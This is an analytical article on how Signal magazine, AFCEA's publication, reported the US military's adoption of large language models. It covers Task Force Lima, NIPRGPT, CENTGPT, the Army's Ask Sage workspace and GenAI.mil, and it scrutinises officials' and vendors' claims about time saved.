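# Signal magazine's reporting on generative AI and large language models in the US military

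## What Signal is and how its reporting on language models is made

Signal is a monthly magazine and news website about military communications, computing and intelligence. Its publisher is AFCEA International, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, a membership body for military personnel, government officials and the companies that sell to them. Both date from 1946. Since 2023 Signal has reported how the US military took up generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code on request. Most of this coverage concerns large language models, the programs behind chat tools such as ChatGPT. It runs from Task Force Lima, a study group that the Pentagon set up in 2023, to the chat tools that soldiers and civilian staff now use at work. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.)

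Much of this reporting consists of what officials said, often at AFCEA events. Its reliability depends partly on how the association works and who funds it.

### The association and its magazine

AFCEA's *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security* (2026), a brochure for prospective members, puts the association's size at more than 30,000 individuals and 1,700 companies, in about 140 chapters around the world. The individuals range from enlisted soldiers to senior executives. Bruce Crawford, a retired Army lieutenant general, runs the association. Susan Lawrence, also a retired Army lieutenant general, ran it before him.

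US tax law classes AFCEA with business leagues and chambers of commerce. According to the tax data in ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*, it took in $26.1 million in the fiscal year to September 2024. "Program services", the tax form's term for what a nonprofit earns through its own activities, made up 90.8% of that, and none came from donations. Conferences are a large part of these activities. They accounted for $10.8 million of the $23.0 million that AFCEA spent in fiscal 2023, according to the filing republished in Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association International*. Revenue also fell from $18.6 million in fiscal 2019 to about $13 million in each of the next two years, when the pandemic shut down large events. Government and military staff register for free, so most of the conference money presumably comes from companies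 that exhibit, sponsor and attend.

Signal's average circulation, print and digital together, was 33,500 in fiscal 2025, according to AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), a price list for advertisers. Half of the active-duty readers are officers and a third are enlisted. Of the readers in industry, 34% have retired from the military or government and do similar work in the private sector. In a 2020 survey of members and subscribers, nearly two-thirds said they had a part in buying decisions, and AI was among the products that 20% were evaluating or buying. The survey predates ChatGPT and AFCEA cites it to sell advertising, so its figures are a rough guide at best. Members receive the magazine free, and others pay $40 a year for digital or $59 for print.

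Signal has its own journalists and promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting". It is also AFCEA's official publication, and SIGNAL Media's *About SIGNAL* describes a staff who "care deeply about AFCEA and believe in its mission". AFCEA needs the officials Signal interviews to speak at its conferences, and the companies Signal covers to exhibit and advertise, though there is no evidence that it dictates stories. SIGNAL Media's *TechNet Cyber 2025 Coverage* (2025), for example, introduces a podcast interview with Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, director of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, and in the same paragraph invites readers to register for the AFCEA conference where Stanton would give a keynote. Signal sometimes discloses the connection. Its report on a 2026 intelligence summit ends with a note that AFCEA is a co-host and that Signal is AFCEA's official outlet, but its report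 on language models from TechNet Augusta 2024, another AFCEA conference, has no such note.

### Types of article

That Augusta report, SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Army Gives Update on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, is typical of Signal's accounts of conference speeches. Its only source is Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, who described what the Army had learned from an experiment with language models. Garciga said that chat programs were useful if the system had a narrow focus, and that AI assistants had drafted responses that staff then reviewed. The report does not give the number of users, any measure of usefulness or an account of how the Army ran the experiment. A reporter can check that such a piece matches the speech, but can hardly check whether the speaker's claims are true.

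Signal's reports of speeches can sometimes be checked against other outlets' coverage. MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, covered a speech that Signal also covered and reported that the Army had launched nine language-model efforts, a figure Signal did not include. Breaking Defense (2023) and Signal both covered a warning about generative AI that the Pentagon's AI chief gave at TechNet Cyber in 2023. When two outlets agree on a quotation, it is probably accurate, though both still rely on what the speaker said.

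SIGNAL Media's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025) is based on an interview with Garciga about the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a chat service the Army opened that May. The article is longer and more concrete than the speech report, with named offices and figures for time saved, but the figures come from Garciga. Its other sources are the Army's public affairs staff and unnamed software vendors, who want to run their own AI models on the Army's data and say that this could make work smoother. It quotes no user, no auditor and no competitor of Ask Sage, the company that supplies the AI. Some of the framing is also loose. To show that the tool is useful "in combat", the article describes command groups looking for contract data.

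Readers cannot easily tell from an interview alone what it leaves out. Signal's interview with Garciga described the new tool's benefits but did not mention that the Army had banned earlier government language models, which bears directly on why it wanted a replacement. Garciga had told Breaking Defense about the ban the month before, explaining that the earlier models lacked features of the new workspace (*Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*, 2025).

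News based on company announcements starts from what the company wants known. One such item listed by SIGNAL Media, with a headline that begins "Starburst Advances Defense Innovation", is about Starburst's programme for start-ups rather than language models. The company is usually the only party able to confirm the details, and such news is likely to leave out prices, failed trials and rival products.

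Companies can also buy articles. According to the media planner, a company can pay $16,500 for a two-page feature on a topic of its choice, for which a professional magazine writer interviews the company's experts. For $6,825, a Signal journalist interviews its executives on video, and a summary article goes on Signal's website. Signal must approve the material, and the advertiser then has "final approval." AFCEA's *Sponsored Content* makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of the content they supply, though AFCEA may reject anything it considers false or misleading. The advertising terms refer to federal disclosure requirements, so paid pieces should carry a label. Readers may want to check for one before treating an interview with a company executive as news.

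Outside experts write for Signal too. SIGNAL Media's *Writers Guidelines* give preference to programme managers, engineers and others who work on a technology over public affairs and marketing departments. An article that promotes a single product is likely to count as sponsored content. Some articles come through contests. The defence contractor ManTech sponsored one on cyber operations in 2023, which nearly two dozen people entered, and AFCEA (2023) announced that Signal would print the best three entries.

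These authors often know more about their subject than a reporter could learn in an interview, but they may also have built the system they describe or hope to sell it. Signal's editors revise for "consistency, clarity and style", and the guidelines include no fact-checking step. The guidelines also forbid footnotes, so readers largely have to trust the evidence or search for it themselves. Authors who need official clearance must get it before they submit, so an officer's article may already lack material that a superior or security reviewer removed.

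"Disruptive by Design" is a monthly column for early-career AFCEA members. The rules in SIGNAL Media's *Disruptive By Design* require the author to belong to AFCEA and its Emerging Leaders, a programme for members under 40, and limit each column to 600 words. The general guidelines for guest authors also apply, so the editing is probably no stricter than for other guest articles. One column, on securing the internet's address system, was by a policy manager at Infoblox, which sells products for that purpose. AFCEA prints the author's employer beside the column, so readers can at least make the connection. The column is best read as opinion from inside the profession, because 600 words leave little room for evidence or objections.

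### How a language model produces text

Many of the claims in these articles are about errors and ways to reduce them, and are hard to follow without some idea of how the programs work. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could follow. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

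Suppose a soldier asks which Army regulation covers the wearing of uniforms. The number AR 670-1 follows such phrases in many training documents, so the model gives it a high probability and answers correctly. Now suppose the soldier asks for the number of a local policy memo that appears nowhere in the training text. The model follows the same procedure, and a number in the usual format may well score highest, because sentences like this normally contain one. The result is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact, and it looks as confident as the correct answer.

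Developers train models to answer "I don't know" more often, and newer models hallucinate less. But Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that hallucination will persist as long as models work by predicting the next word, and that models do better where good training text is plentiful and experts agree. Military questions therefore call for some caution, since many internal procedures never appear in public text.

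One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a collection of documents, such as current regulations, for passages that match the question. It then gives the model those passages along with the question, so that the answer can draw on them. Staff can update the collection without changing the model, and an answer can cite the document it came from. This probably explains Garciga's remark in Augusta that "file curation" helps, since an answer can be no better than the files it draws on.

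Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong text. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI search summary presented "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact because it had drawn on an April Fool's joke. Retrieved documents may also contradict one another, or an attacker may have planted false ones. In a military setting, an outdated version of a regulation would be enough to cause trouble.

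Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised material, such as military reports, which changes the internal numbers that determine its predictions. It can teach a model the vocabulary and format of a staff document, but it is poorly suited to rules that change every month, since each change would need more training. The Army wants both developers and soldiers to be able to fine-tune models in its new command-and-control system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Shao warns of side effects, citing research in which training for one purpose distorted a model's behaviour in other areas. A fine-tuned model may also repeat parts of its training material to anyone who uses it, so sensitive documents need as much care in training as they do in a chat window.

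### Which data a chat tool may handle

A document's sensitivity determines which chat tool, if any, may process it. A large class of government information is not secret, but law or policy restricts who may see it. The US government calls this controlled unclassified information, or CUI. Examples include personnel records and some technical data from contractors. A soldier who pastes such a record into a public chatbot sends it to a company's servers, outside the military's control.

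The military keeps information of different sensitivity on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), and SIPRNet carries information up to the secret level. A chat tool on NIPRNet may not process secret documents, so the Army has to run a tool on each network to serve both kinds of work. Its chatbot CamoGPT handles classified data on SIPRNet and unclassified data on NIPRNet, according to the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*.

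The Pentagon uses a scale of security authorisations called Impact Levels for the commercial data centres where most large models run. Level 2 is for information fit for public release. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), with stricter controls at Level 5, and Level 6 covers information up to secret. "Impact Level 5" in an article about a chat tool therefore means that the Pentagon has approved the cloud service for CUI. The authorisation concerns data protection, not the accuracy of the model's answers. In the interview on the Army's workspace, Signal lists "controlled unclassified information accreditation" among the tool's features but doesn't give the level, so readers can't tell from the article which controls apply.

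### Undated pages and a closed archive

Stored copies of Signal's web pages often show no date, which makes them harder to use because tools in this field can become outdated within months. The events mentioned in an article usually allow an estimate. In the workspace interview, Signal says that the service opened in May and that TechNet Augusta 2025 will take place "later this month", which puts the article in August 2025. The speech report can be no older than the 2024 conference it describes. Articles that mention no such events are harder to date, and their order may be uncertain.

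Much of the archive is also closed to non-subscribers. Some pages from SIGNAL Media show only a subscription notice, and the digital issues require a login. Any account of Signal's coverage drawn from the open web, including the one in the following sections, therefore relies on a set of articles that nobody selected for research. It can show what Signal published in particular articles, but not how often Signal wrote about language models or that it never raised a given problem. Print features are probably the largest gap. Signal allows guest authors, at least, about twice as many words in print as online, so some of the more detailed articles may be available only to subscribers.

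## The first debate in 2023 and Task Force Lima

At AFCEA's TechNet Cyber conference in Baltimore in early May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, two senior Pentagon officials spoke about generative AI on successive days. One wanted the military to adopt it quickly, and the other was alarmed by it. Three months later, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out where such tools could help and where they were too risky.

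### Two speeches in Baltimore

Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, then director of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, gave a keynote speech on 2 May. About a minute in, Skinner revealed that ChatGPT had written the remarks so far and that voice software had spoken them. HSToday (2023) republished the agency's account, in which Skinner calls generative AI "probably one of the most disruptive technologies" in a very long time. Skinner also cited a medical study in which about 80% of AI answers were better than a professional's, but the account does not identify the study or who judged the answers. Skinner ended by asking the companies present for help understanding the technology's uses "faster and better than the adversary", according to DefenseScoop's *DISA boss asks for industry help to leverage generative AI* (2023).

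Craig Martell, head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), took questions on stage the next day. He had previously run machine learning at Lyft and Dropbox. Asked about ChatGPT, he replied, "I'm scared to death. That's my opinion."

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer 'scared to death' of potential for AI* (2023) gives the fullest version of the reasoning. Developers train ChatGPT to write fluently, so it sounds authoritative even when it is wrong, and it is sometimes wrong because it does not understand context. People therefore believe it when they should not. Martell argued that this also makes it a "perfect tool for disinformation", since an adversary can use it to produce convincing falsehoods. The military lacked the tools it needed to detect this and warn people.

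Many of the vendors in the room were selling AI products. Martell asked them not to "just sell us the generation" but to work on detection too. In Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT*, detection meant software that distinguishes AI-generated text from human writing. In Signal's version, Martell wanted tools "to decide when it's right and when it's wrong". Software that recognises AI writing could help to expose an influence campaign, but it could not show a staff officer whether an AI summary was correct, which requires checking the summary against a reliable source.

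Signal's report of the talk, AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI*, is mostly about Martell's plans for the Pentagon's data. It also covers the danger of misplaced trust and adds Martell's advice to use ChatGPT only for fun unless one is willing to check the sources. It does not mention disinformation, which Breaking Defense put in its headline. AFCEA's *TechNet Cyber 2023 Coverage* (2023) lists eight Signal stories from the event. None of the headlines mentions Skinner's speech, though "In ChatGPT We Trust, or at Least Research" may be connected with it.

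The two officials probably disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Skinner told reporters that generative AI was not frightening, but the keynote had also covered the need to protect against it. Stephen Wallace, DISA's chief technology officer, and Martell disagreed more clearly about data labelling, the work of marking up examples for an AI to learn from. Wallace named it as a possible use for generative AI, but Martell said that AI tools for labelling "just don't work" and that human experts had to do it.

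### How Task Force Lima collected and sorted ideas

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, established Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023. It was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department, according to the launch notice from CDAO (2023). "Lima" is the military code word for the letter L, as in large language model. The task force kept the name when its scope soon grew to include other generative AI. Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, a Navy supply officer with an engineering degree, led it. Hicks gave the group 18 months. Lugo approved of the limit, saying in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) that without one the group would "start studying this problem forever".

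The task force had a core team of about 15 and some 500 contacts elsewhere, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. It could not issue rules. Its findings went to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, which would use them in policy, as Akin's *DoD Unveils Generative AI/LLM Task Force* (2023) explains. Within a month the task force had drafted interim guidance for the department. Lugo said the two main points were that existing rules still applied and that people remained accountable for anything they produced with an AI tool. Few staff saw the guidance because its classification restricted who could read it. The military services could set stricter rules, and the Space Force soon paused the use of web-based tools.

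The task force invited the whole department to submit ideas for using the technology via an online portal. *Revolutionizing Operations* (Laje, 2023) reports that David Markowitz, the Army's chief data officer, said at an AFCEA conference that August that he expected the task force to examine "thirty plus" uses. By 30 November it had 184, according to *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), CDAO's slides for industry. By March 2024 Lugo put the number at nearly 230. One proposal was for a tool to answer staff questions from personnel policies, and another was to help chaplains write sermons.

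The slides also describe a more demanding case, in which a plans officer has to update a war plan whose annexes take too long to read. The officer's team feeds the documents to a language model, which drafts summaries with citations for the planners to check closely. The slides list the ways this could go wrong, including text that contradicts military doctrine and planners who assume the model knows the subject.

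Lugo's team grouped the proposals by the ability they required, such as summarising or conversation, and considered how complex and risky each was. It began with low-risk work. For each group, it wanted an "acceptability criterion" to define how good a tool had to be and a "maturity model" to rate the tools. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which need more capable software on some roads than on others. By this logic, a tool that summarises news could pass with more errors than one that calculates fuel for an operation.

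The rating was to cover accuracy, completeness and whether a reader could trace an answer to its source. The task force asked companies to propose how the rating should work. In February 2024 Scale AI said it would build tests of language models for the Pentagon, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Pentagon needed this expertise, but companies that help write a standard may favour one that their own products meet. Lugo said the task force stayed neutral between companies so it could be an "honest broker".

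At the CSIS event in March 2024, Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran a series of Pentagon experiments, described an early trial in which two groups of military staff had a short time to recommend how to move supplies. One group had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and the other did not. Strohmeyer said such tools were proving valuable for searching open-source information and writing first drafts, but he gave no figures for speed or errors, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI improved the plans.

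### The December 2024 summary and the Rapid Capabilities Cell

The task force closed in December 2024, about two months early. Only a summary of its final report, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, is public. It lists hallucinations first among the technical problems that limit where the military can use generative AI, followed by answers that nobody can explain, security weaknesses and a shortage of good tests. The task force did not expect these problems to disappear completely. It advised leaders to use the technology only where it was well suited, and noted that commercial developers were already reducing hallucinations.

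The advice was to use commercial models wherever possible and to do military research only where they fell short. In late 2023 Hicks had said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But Lugo estimated that building a large general-purpose model would cost about half a billion dollars, plus the cost of regular updates, and saw "no point" in competing with the companies that made such models. The difficulty was running the newest commercial models on closed military networks and keeping them up to date.

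Even the most advanced trials did not have enough computing power, and the task force urged the Pentagon to tell suppliers how much classified cloud computing it would need. The task force also found that slow security approvals for networks and procurement rules written for hardware were holding the technology back. The public summary has no error rates, test results or costs, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports these findings.

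CDAO recommended closing the task force as an independent unit and dividing its work among several offices. However, CDAO leads all eight of the follow-up tasks listed in the summary.

At the same time, the Pentagon announced Task Force Lima's successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. This CDAO team's job was to get tools into use, working with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. In *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, Clark describes four initial pilots, two for warfighting and two for management, and $40 million for small businesses. The cell took over 15 areas of use that Task Force Lima had identified. Lugo had started with low-risk work, but the areas listed in CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* include command and control, weapons development and cyber operations.

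Within about a year and a half, the Pentagon had moved well beyond pilot projects. All its staff can now use commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, through the GenAI.mil platform, according to CDAO's project list. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes another project to add AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to command-and-control systems.

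### A panel report and a column in Signal

While Task Force Lima was collecting ideas, Signal covered a panel at AFCEA's Alamo ACE conference in San Antonio on 15 November, evidently in 2023. The report, AFCEA's *Advice for Military Applied Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly for companies that want to sell AI to the military. Jay Bonci, the Air Force's chief technology officer, told them to start from a military task: "Find a mission thread and pull on it." Jon Carbone of the security company Forcepoint agreed, and warned that the military was adding ever more complex algorithms to systems it did not fully understand.

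Bill Streilein, CDAO's chief technology officer, had the most to say about language models. He wanted the military to adopt them in a "cautious, optimistic, skeptical way", and only for uses where there was "justified confidence". Signal does not explain how anyone would establish that confidence, although CDAO was then asking industry for ideas on rating accuracy and traceability. Streilein also said that the department had collected "around 200" uses. The task force's slides listed 184 two weeks later, so the figure in Signal was rounded up but roughly right.

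Richard White, a chief engineer at the defence contractor Leidos, returned to Martell's point about trust. He said users expect a reliable answer and tend to treat whatever appears on the screen as one. Signal reports the warning but gives no example of a false answer. The successes in the article did not come from language models. Streilein's "shining" example was predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a vehicle will need repair. That may well be a real achievement, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can summarise intelligence reports accurately.

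AFCEA's *Leveraging Large Language Models in the DoD*, an undated "Disruptive by Design" column, has a much more impatient tone. Its author, Aitzaz Nathaniel, is chief technology officer of OMNI and also runs KLedger, which sells software to government contractors. Nathaniel wrote it "with the aid of ChatGPT" but does not say which parts the program wrote or how anyone checked them.

Nathaniel blames the Pentagon's slow progress on its security approvals, its fear of unknown risks and its outdated policies. The main example is the Impact Level 5 authorisation for cloud services, which can cause long delays. Nathaniel proposes a faster approval process designed for language models, partnerships with companies and universities, staff training and more flexible policy, but does not say how long approval takes or which security checks could safely be dropped. The complaint has some official support,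 since Task Force Lima later reached a similar conclusion about slow approvals. The task force made the more specific proposal of provisional authorisations for language models on the main commercial clouds.

### Does competition require faster adoption?

In the column, Nathaniel claims that Russia and China "have already started leveraging LLMs" while American rules cause delay. Nathaniel argues that the United States could fall behind and should remove these barriers, but names no Russian or Chinese system and cites no source.

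In AFCEA's *U.S. Army Launches Generative AI Platform in Groundbreaking Move*, Nic Chaillan says China has put "Baidu GPT", a model from the Chinese technology company Baidu, on its top-secret networks. Chaillan is chief executive of Ask Sage, which sells a generative AI platform to the Army. He argues that China also has more people and moves quickly, so the United States needs generative AI to keep up. Signal doesn't explain how he knows what is on the networks or quote anyone else on the subject. Few outsiders could confirm his claim, and his company profits if the Pentagon accepts his argument.

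Government officials have made similar claims. When launching the Rapid Capabilities Cell, Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, said that AI adoption by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea was accelerating. The announcement gives no evidence for this. Jude Sunderbruch, head of the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, saw less of a gap. Vergun's *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* reports Sunderbruch's view that the United States and its main competitors were all just starting to use AI. Skinner's prediction in Baltimore also complicates the argument, because Skinner expected generative AI to do little for "high-end adversaries" and much more for weaker ones trying to catch up, according to *Generative AI providing fuel for hackers, DISA director Skinner says* (Demarest, 2023). But that was a 2023 forecast about hacking, and the models have improved greatly since.

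Chaillan's claim about China, even if true, would not show that the Pentagon should loosen its security checks. A model on a secret network may help or mislead the people who rely on it, and Chaillan does not say what China's military has gained. The argument also depends on approvals being the main cause of delay. Task Force Lima found that they were one cause, but faster approvals would not supply the missing computing power or trained staff.

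A stronger argument for moving quickly is that organisations learn what a tool is good for by using it, so a military that starts late may take years to catch up, even if it can buy the same models. That is a good reason to run more trials soon, as Task Force Lima recommended, but a weaker one for relaxing the protection of sensitive data. In AFCEA's *DISA Highlights AI and Analytics for DoD Cybersecurity* (2024), Skinner describes Chinese hackers targeting infrastructure and technology that the Pentagon relies on, and Chinese military documents that cite DISA's own publications. A chat tool full of military documents would be an obvious target for such hackers, and the security checks that Nathaniel wants to speed up are part of its protection.

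## The chat tools and the gains claimed for them

While Task Force Lima was still collecting ideas, the military services began giving their staff chat tools. Signal reported on several of these tools, and some of the people it quoted claimed that they saved a great deal of time.

### NIPRGPT and CENTGPT

The Air Force opened NIPRGPT on 10 June 2024 to its airmen, Space Force guardians, civilian employees and contractors. Signal's *Air Force Enables ‘Responsible’ Experimenting With Generative AI* traces the tool to Dark Saber, a software platform that the Air Force Research Laboratory developed in Rome, New York. NIPRGPT ran on NIPRNet, the unclassified network, and officials expected people to use it for correspondence, background papers and computer code. Five months later, the laboratory's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, said in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental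 NIPRGPT chatbot* that people were using it to summarise and draft documents and to help with code.

The launch report has no figures for time saved, and officials presented the tool as an experiment. Alexis Bonnell, chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory, called it a "critical bridge" until larger commercial tools had passed the military's security checks. The laboratory said the trial would measure computing efficiency, use of resources and compliance with security rules, among other things. These measures could help the Air Force decide what to buy, but they don't show whether a background paper took less time to write or was better. Bullock said one early lesson was that neither the military's own machines nor its commercial suppliers had enough computing power.

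Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, adapted NIPRGPT for SIPRNet so that staff could use it with secret information. The adapted version is called CENTGPT. AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports remarks about it by Sky Moore, the command's chief technology officer, at a conference held by chipmaker Nvidia that October. CENTGPT had a little over 500 users, with close to 50 online at a time.

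Moore described three successful uses. Programmers liked having a model on the secret network, and Moore thought code suited the technology because mistakes show up quickly when a program doesn't produce the expected output. (Some mistakes don't, such as security flaws in code that otherwise works.) Disclosure officers, who decide which documents the command can release to partner nations or the public, used CENTGPT for a first sort. Other staff used it to summarise long documents and to look things up without switching to a computer on another network.

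Moore also described a failure, which Signal's sources rarely do. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, attacks on US forces in the region increased and the command had much more to report. Staff wanted a language model to summarise meetings and put the results into different templates for the Joint Staff, the National Security Council and others. But the list of people who had to present changed every time, and the team could not find a set prompt that reliably gave good summaries. Newer models might well manage this. Describing the failure makes Moore's account more credible, but Moore gave only an impression of the time saved, "seconds, minutes and hours", and did not say how many.

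### Ask Sage and the claim to be first

Ask Sage is a commercial platform that offers models from several companies. The Army started with 400 accounts and about six months later opened the platform to the whole service on cArmy, its general-purpose cloud. In AFCEA's report on the launch, Chaillan, the company's chief executive, says that developers now write code 35 times faster. He also says that acquisition staff complete 50 tasks in the time one used to take, and that officials can analyse thousands of documents in minutes rather than days.

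Chaillan sells the product, and Signal does not report how many people his company timed, what work they were doing or who checked the results. A 35-fold speedup is possible for some pieces of code, but developers also plan, test and wait for approvals. If a developer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, the tool would cut those 16 hours to about 27 minutes but leave the other 24 hours unchanged, so the week's work would go only about 1.6 times faster. The 50-to-1 figure is even harder to interpret because an acquisition "task" could be anything from drafting a paragraph to awarding a contract.

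Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, argued in the same article that such gains would not make staff redundant. In Garciga's example, which presumably uses illustrative numbers, an office that could once handle 10 items can now handle 100, but 1,000 have been waiting for a decade. If the backlog has stayed at 1,000 for ten years, new work arrives about as fast as staff complete it. Assuming the office used to complete 10 items a month and can now complete 100, it could clear 90 old items a month and finish the backlog in just over 11 months. After that it would have ten times the capacity it needed. Garciga's argument therefore holds for the first year or so, and beyond that only if faster service brings in much more work. That could happen, since offices may stop asking for help that takes years to arrive.

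Signal's article says that the Army was the first US military service to put a generative AI platform into operation. The article is undated but probably appeared between late 2024 and mid-2025, because the Army formally launched its workspace, which also runs Ask Sage on cArmy, in May 2025. If so, NIPRGPT was already open to the whole Air Force and Space Force, as Signal had reported. The claim is misleading unless it is limited to commercial products meant for permanent use. The Army could still claim to be first in that category, since the Air Force called its own tool an experiment. Chaillan stressed this distinction, saying "We're not playing and testing things anymore."

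### The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace

The U.S. Army announced the workspace on 15 May 2025 in *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), a press release that the tool had drafted from prompts. The release includes details missing from Signal's later interview with Garciga. The service runs at Impact Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the Army planned to extend it to SIPRNet and more secret networks by the end of that month. Users had a free 30-day trial, after which their organisations had to pay for usage. The Army's contract with Ask Sage allows orders of up to $49 million over five years.

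Garciga told SIGNAL Media that the workspace had also sped up policy work, cutting the time officials took to triage a new Army regulation from up to 120 days to an average of 35. Signal doesn't explain what triage involves, but it is presumably an early review. These figures compare the old maximum with the new average. If the old average was 50 days, for example, the average fell by 30%, not the 71% that the two figures suggest.

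Garciga gave the interview about three months after the launch, so a review that began on launch day and needed 120 days would not yet have finished. An average of completed reviews would leave out the slowest ones and make reviews seem faster than they are. The distortion would be smaller if the figure included reviews from the Army's earlier trials, but Signal does not give the period or the number of regulations it covers.

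### Updating 30,000 position descriptions

The interview's most detailed example is about position descriptions, which set out the duties of a job. Army Human Resources Command wanted 30,000 of them updated. According to Garciga, this would have taken 45 people 30 days by the usual method, but three people with the workspace did it in less than two weeks.

The usual method would have needed 1,350 person-days (45 × 30), while the three people used at most 42 (3 × 14). That is at least a 32-fold reduction in labour, and the saving would be large even if the original estimate was somewhat high.

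However, 42 eight-hour days come to 336 hours, which gave the team about 40 seconds per description to run the tool, read the result and correct any mistakes. The original plan allowed nearly 22 minutes. A person can read perhaps 150 words in 40 seconds, and federal position descriptions often run to several pages, so the three people cannot have read all 30,000 properly. Even if they had spent all 336 hours checking, at five minutes per description, they would have covered about 4,000, or 13%.

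They may have checked a sample, which can be sensible. Checking 300 descriptions chosen at random would take 25 hours at the same pace. If all were correct, the Army could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, though that could still mean up to 300 faulty descriptions. A civilian post's description helps determine its grade and pay, so even a few errors could matter to the people affected.

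Signal does not mention a sample, an error rate or who approved the new texts, and it does not explain what "update" meant. Rewriting the duties of 30,000 jobs would be impressive, but an ordinary find-and-replace program could change an office's name in every file. The article also leaves out the time spent preparing the documents and the cost of running the models.

A U.S. Army release gives a different account of what seems to be the same project. Gabriele Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, says in the release that the Army updated 300,000 "personnel descriptions" in a week, ten times Signal's number in about half the time. Three people doing that would have had about two seconds per description. The release also says each description took 10 minutes to update by hand. At that rate, Signal's 30,000 would have taken 625 person-days rather than 1,350, and the labor would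 have fallen by a factor of about 15 rather than 32. The two accounts may describe different jobs, or one of the totals may be wrong. Either way, the gain depends heavily on a guess about how long the work would have taken by hand.

### Chat tools on ships and in defence intelligence

The Navy's ChatIT uses a ship's technical manuals to answer sailors' questions. Rear Adm. Elizabeth Okano said at a January 2025 panel that it was on about 20 ships and would reach hundreds within months, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Navy Going Big on AI for an Array of Tasks* (2025). Its purpose was readiness, or keeping ships and their equipment fit for use. Signal gives no figures for faster repairs or fewer breakdowns, so the report shows only that the Navy had installed the tool.

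Signal's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (AFCEA, 2026) covers that year's Intelligence and National Security Summit. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency said the agency was spending 90 days building an AI platform with a gateway called ChatDIA. His team was also connecting older datasets so that AI models could use them. The platform was unfinished, so he had no results to report.

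The same article opens with a more dramatic claim. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that under doctrine, one headquarters team is expected to handle 13 or 14 targets a day, while US forces in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war with Iran, struck "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days". But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. Stanley was also comparing one team with an entire operation, and he credited digital tools in general, so his figures are not evidence about chat tools.

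### GenAI.mil replaces most of the early tools

On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all three million of its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, Task Force Lima's successor, led the work, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Like the Army's workspace, GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. At first it offered only Google's Gemini.

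*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. But Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. In August a federal judge ruled those actions illegal.

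The Air Force decided to close NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025 to make way for the new platform. The Army had blocked the tool from its networks that April, but by the end 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

The Army kept more of its own tools. Its AI Integration Center began building CamoGPT in 2024, using internal doctrine and training materials. In DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*, an Army spokesperson explains that people adopted the experimental tool because the service had nothing else to offer them. Once the workspace opened, CamoGPT went back to being a research project, and the Army now uses it to test AI agents. The workspace was also still running in January 2026, with more than 23 models.

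### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil's reported user total grew quickly. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in early February 2026 that the platform had reached 1.1 million unique users. The reported total was 1.5 million by June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

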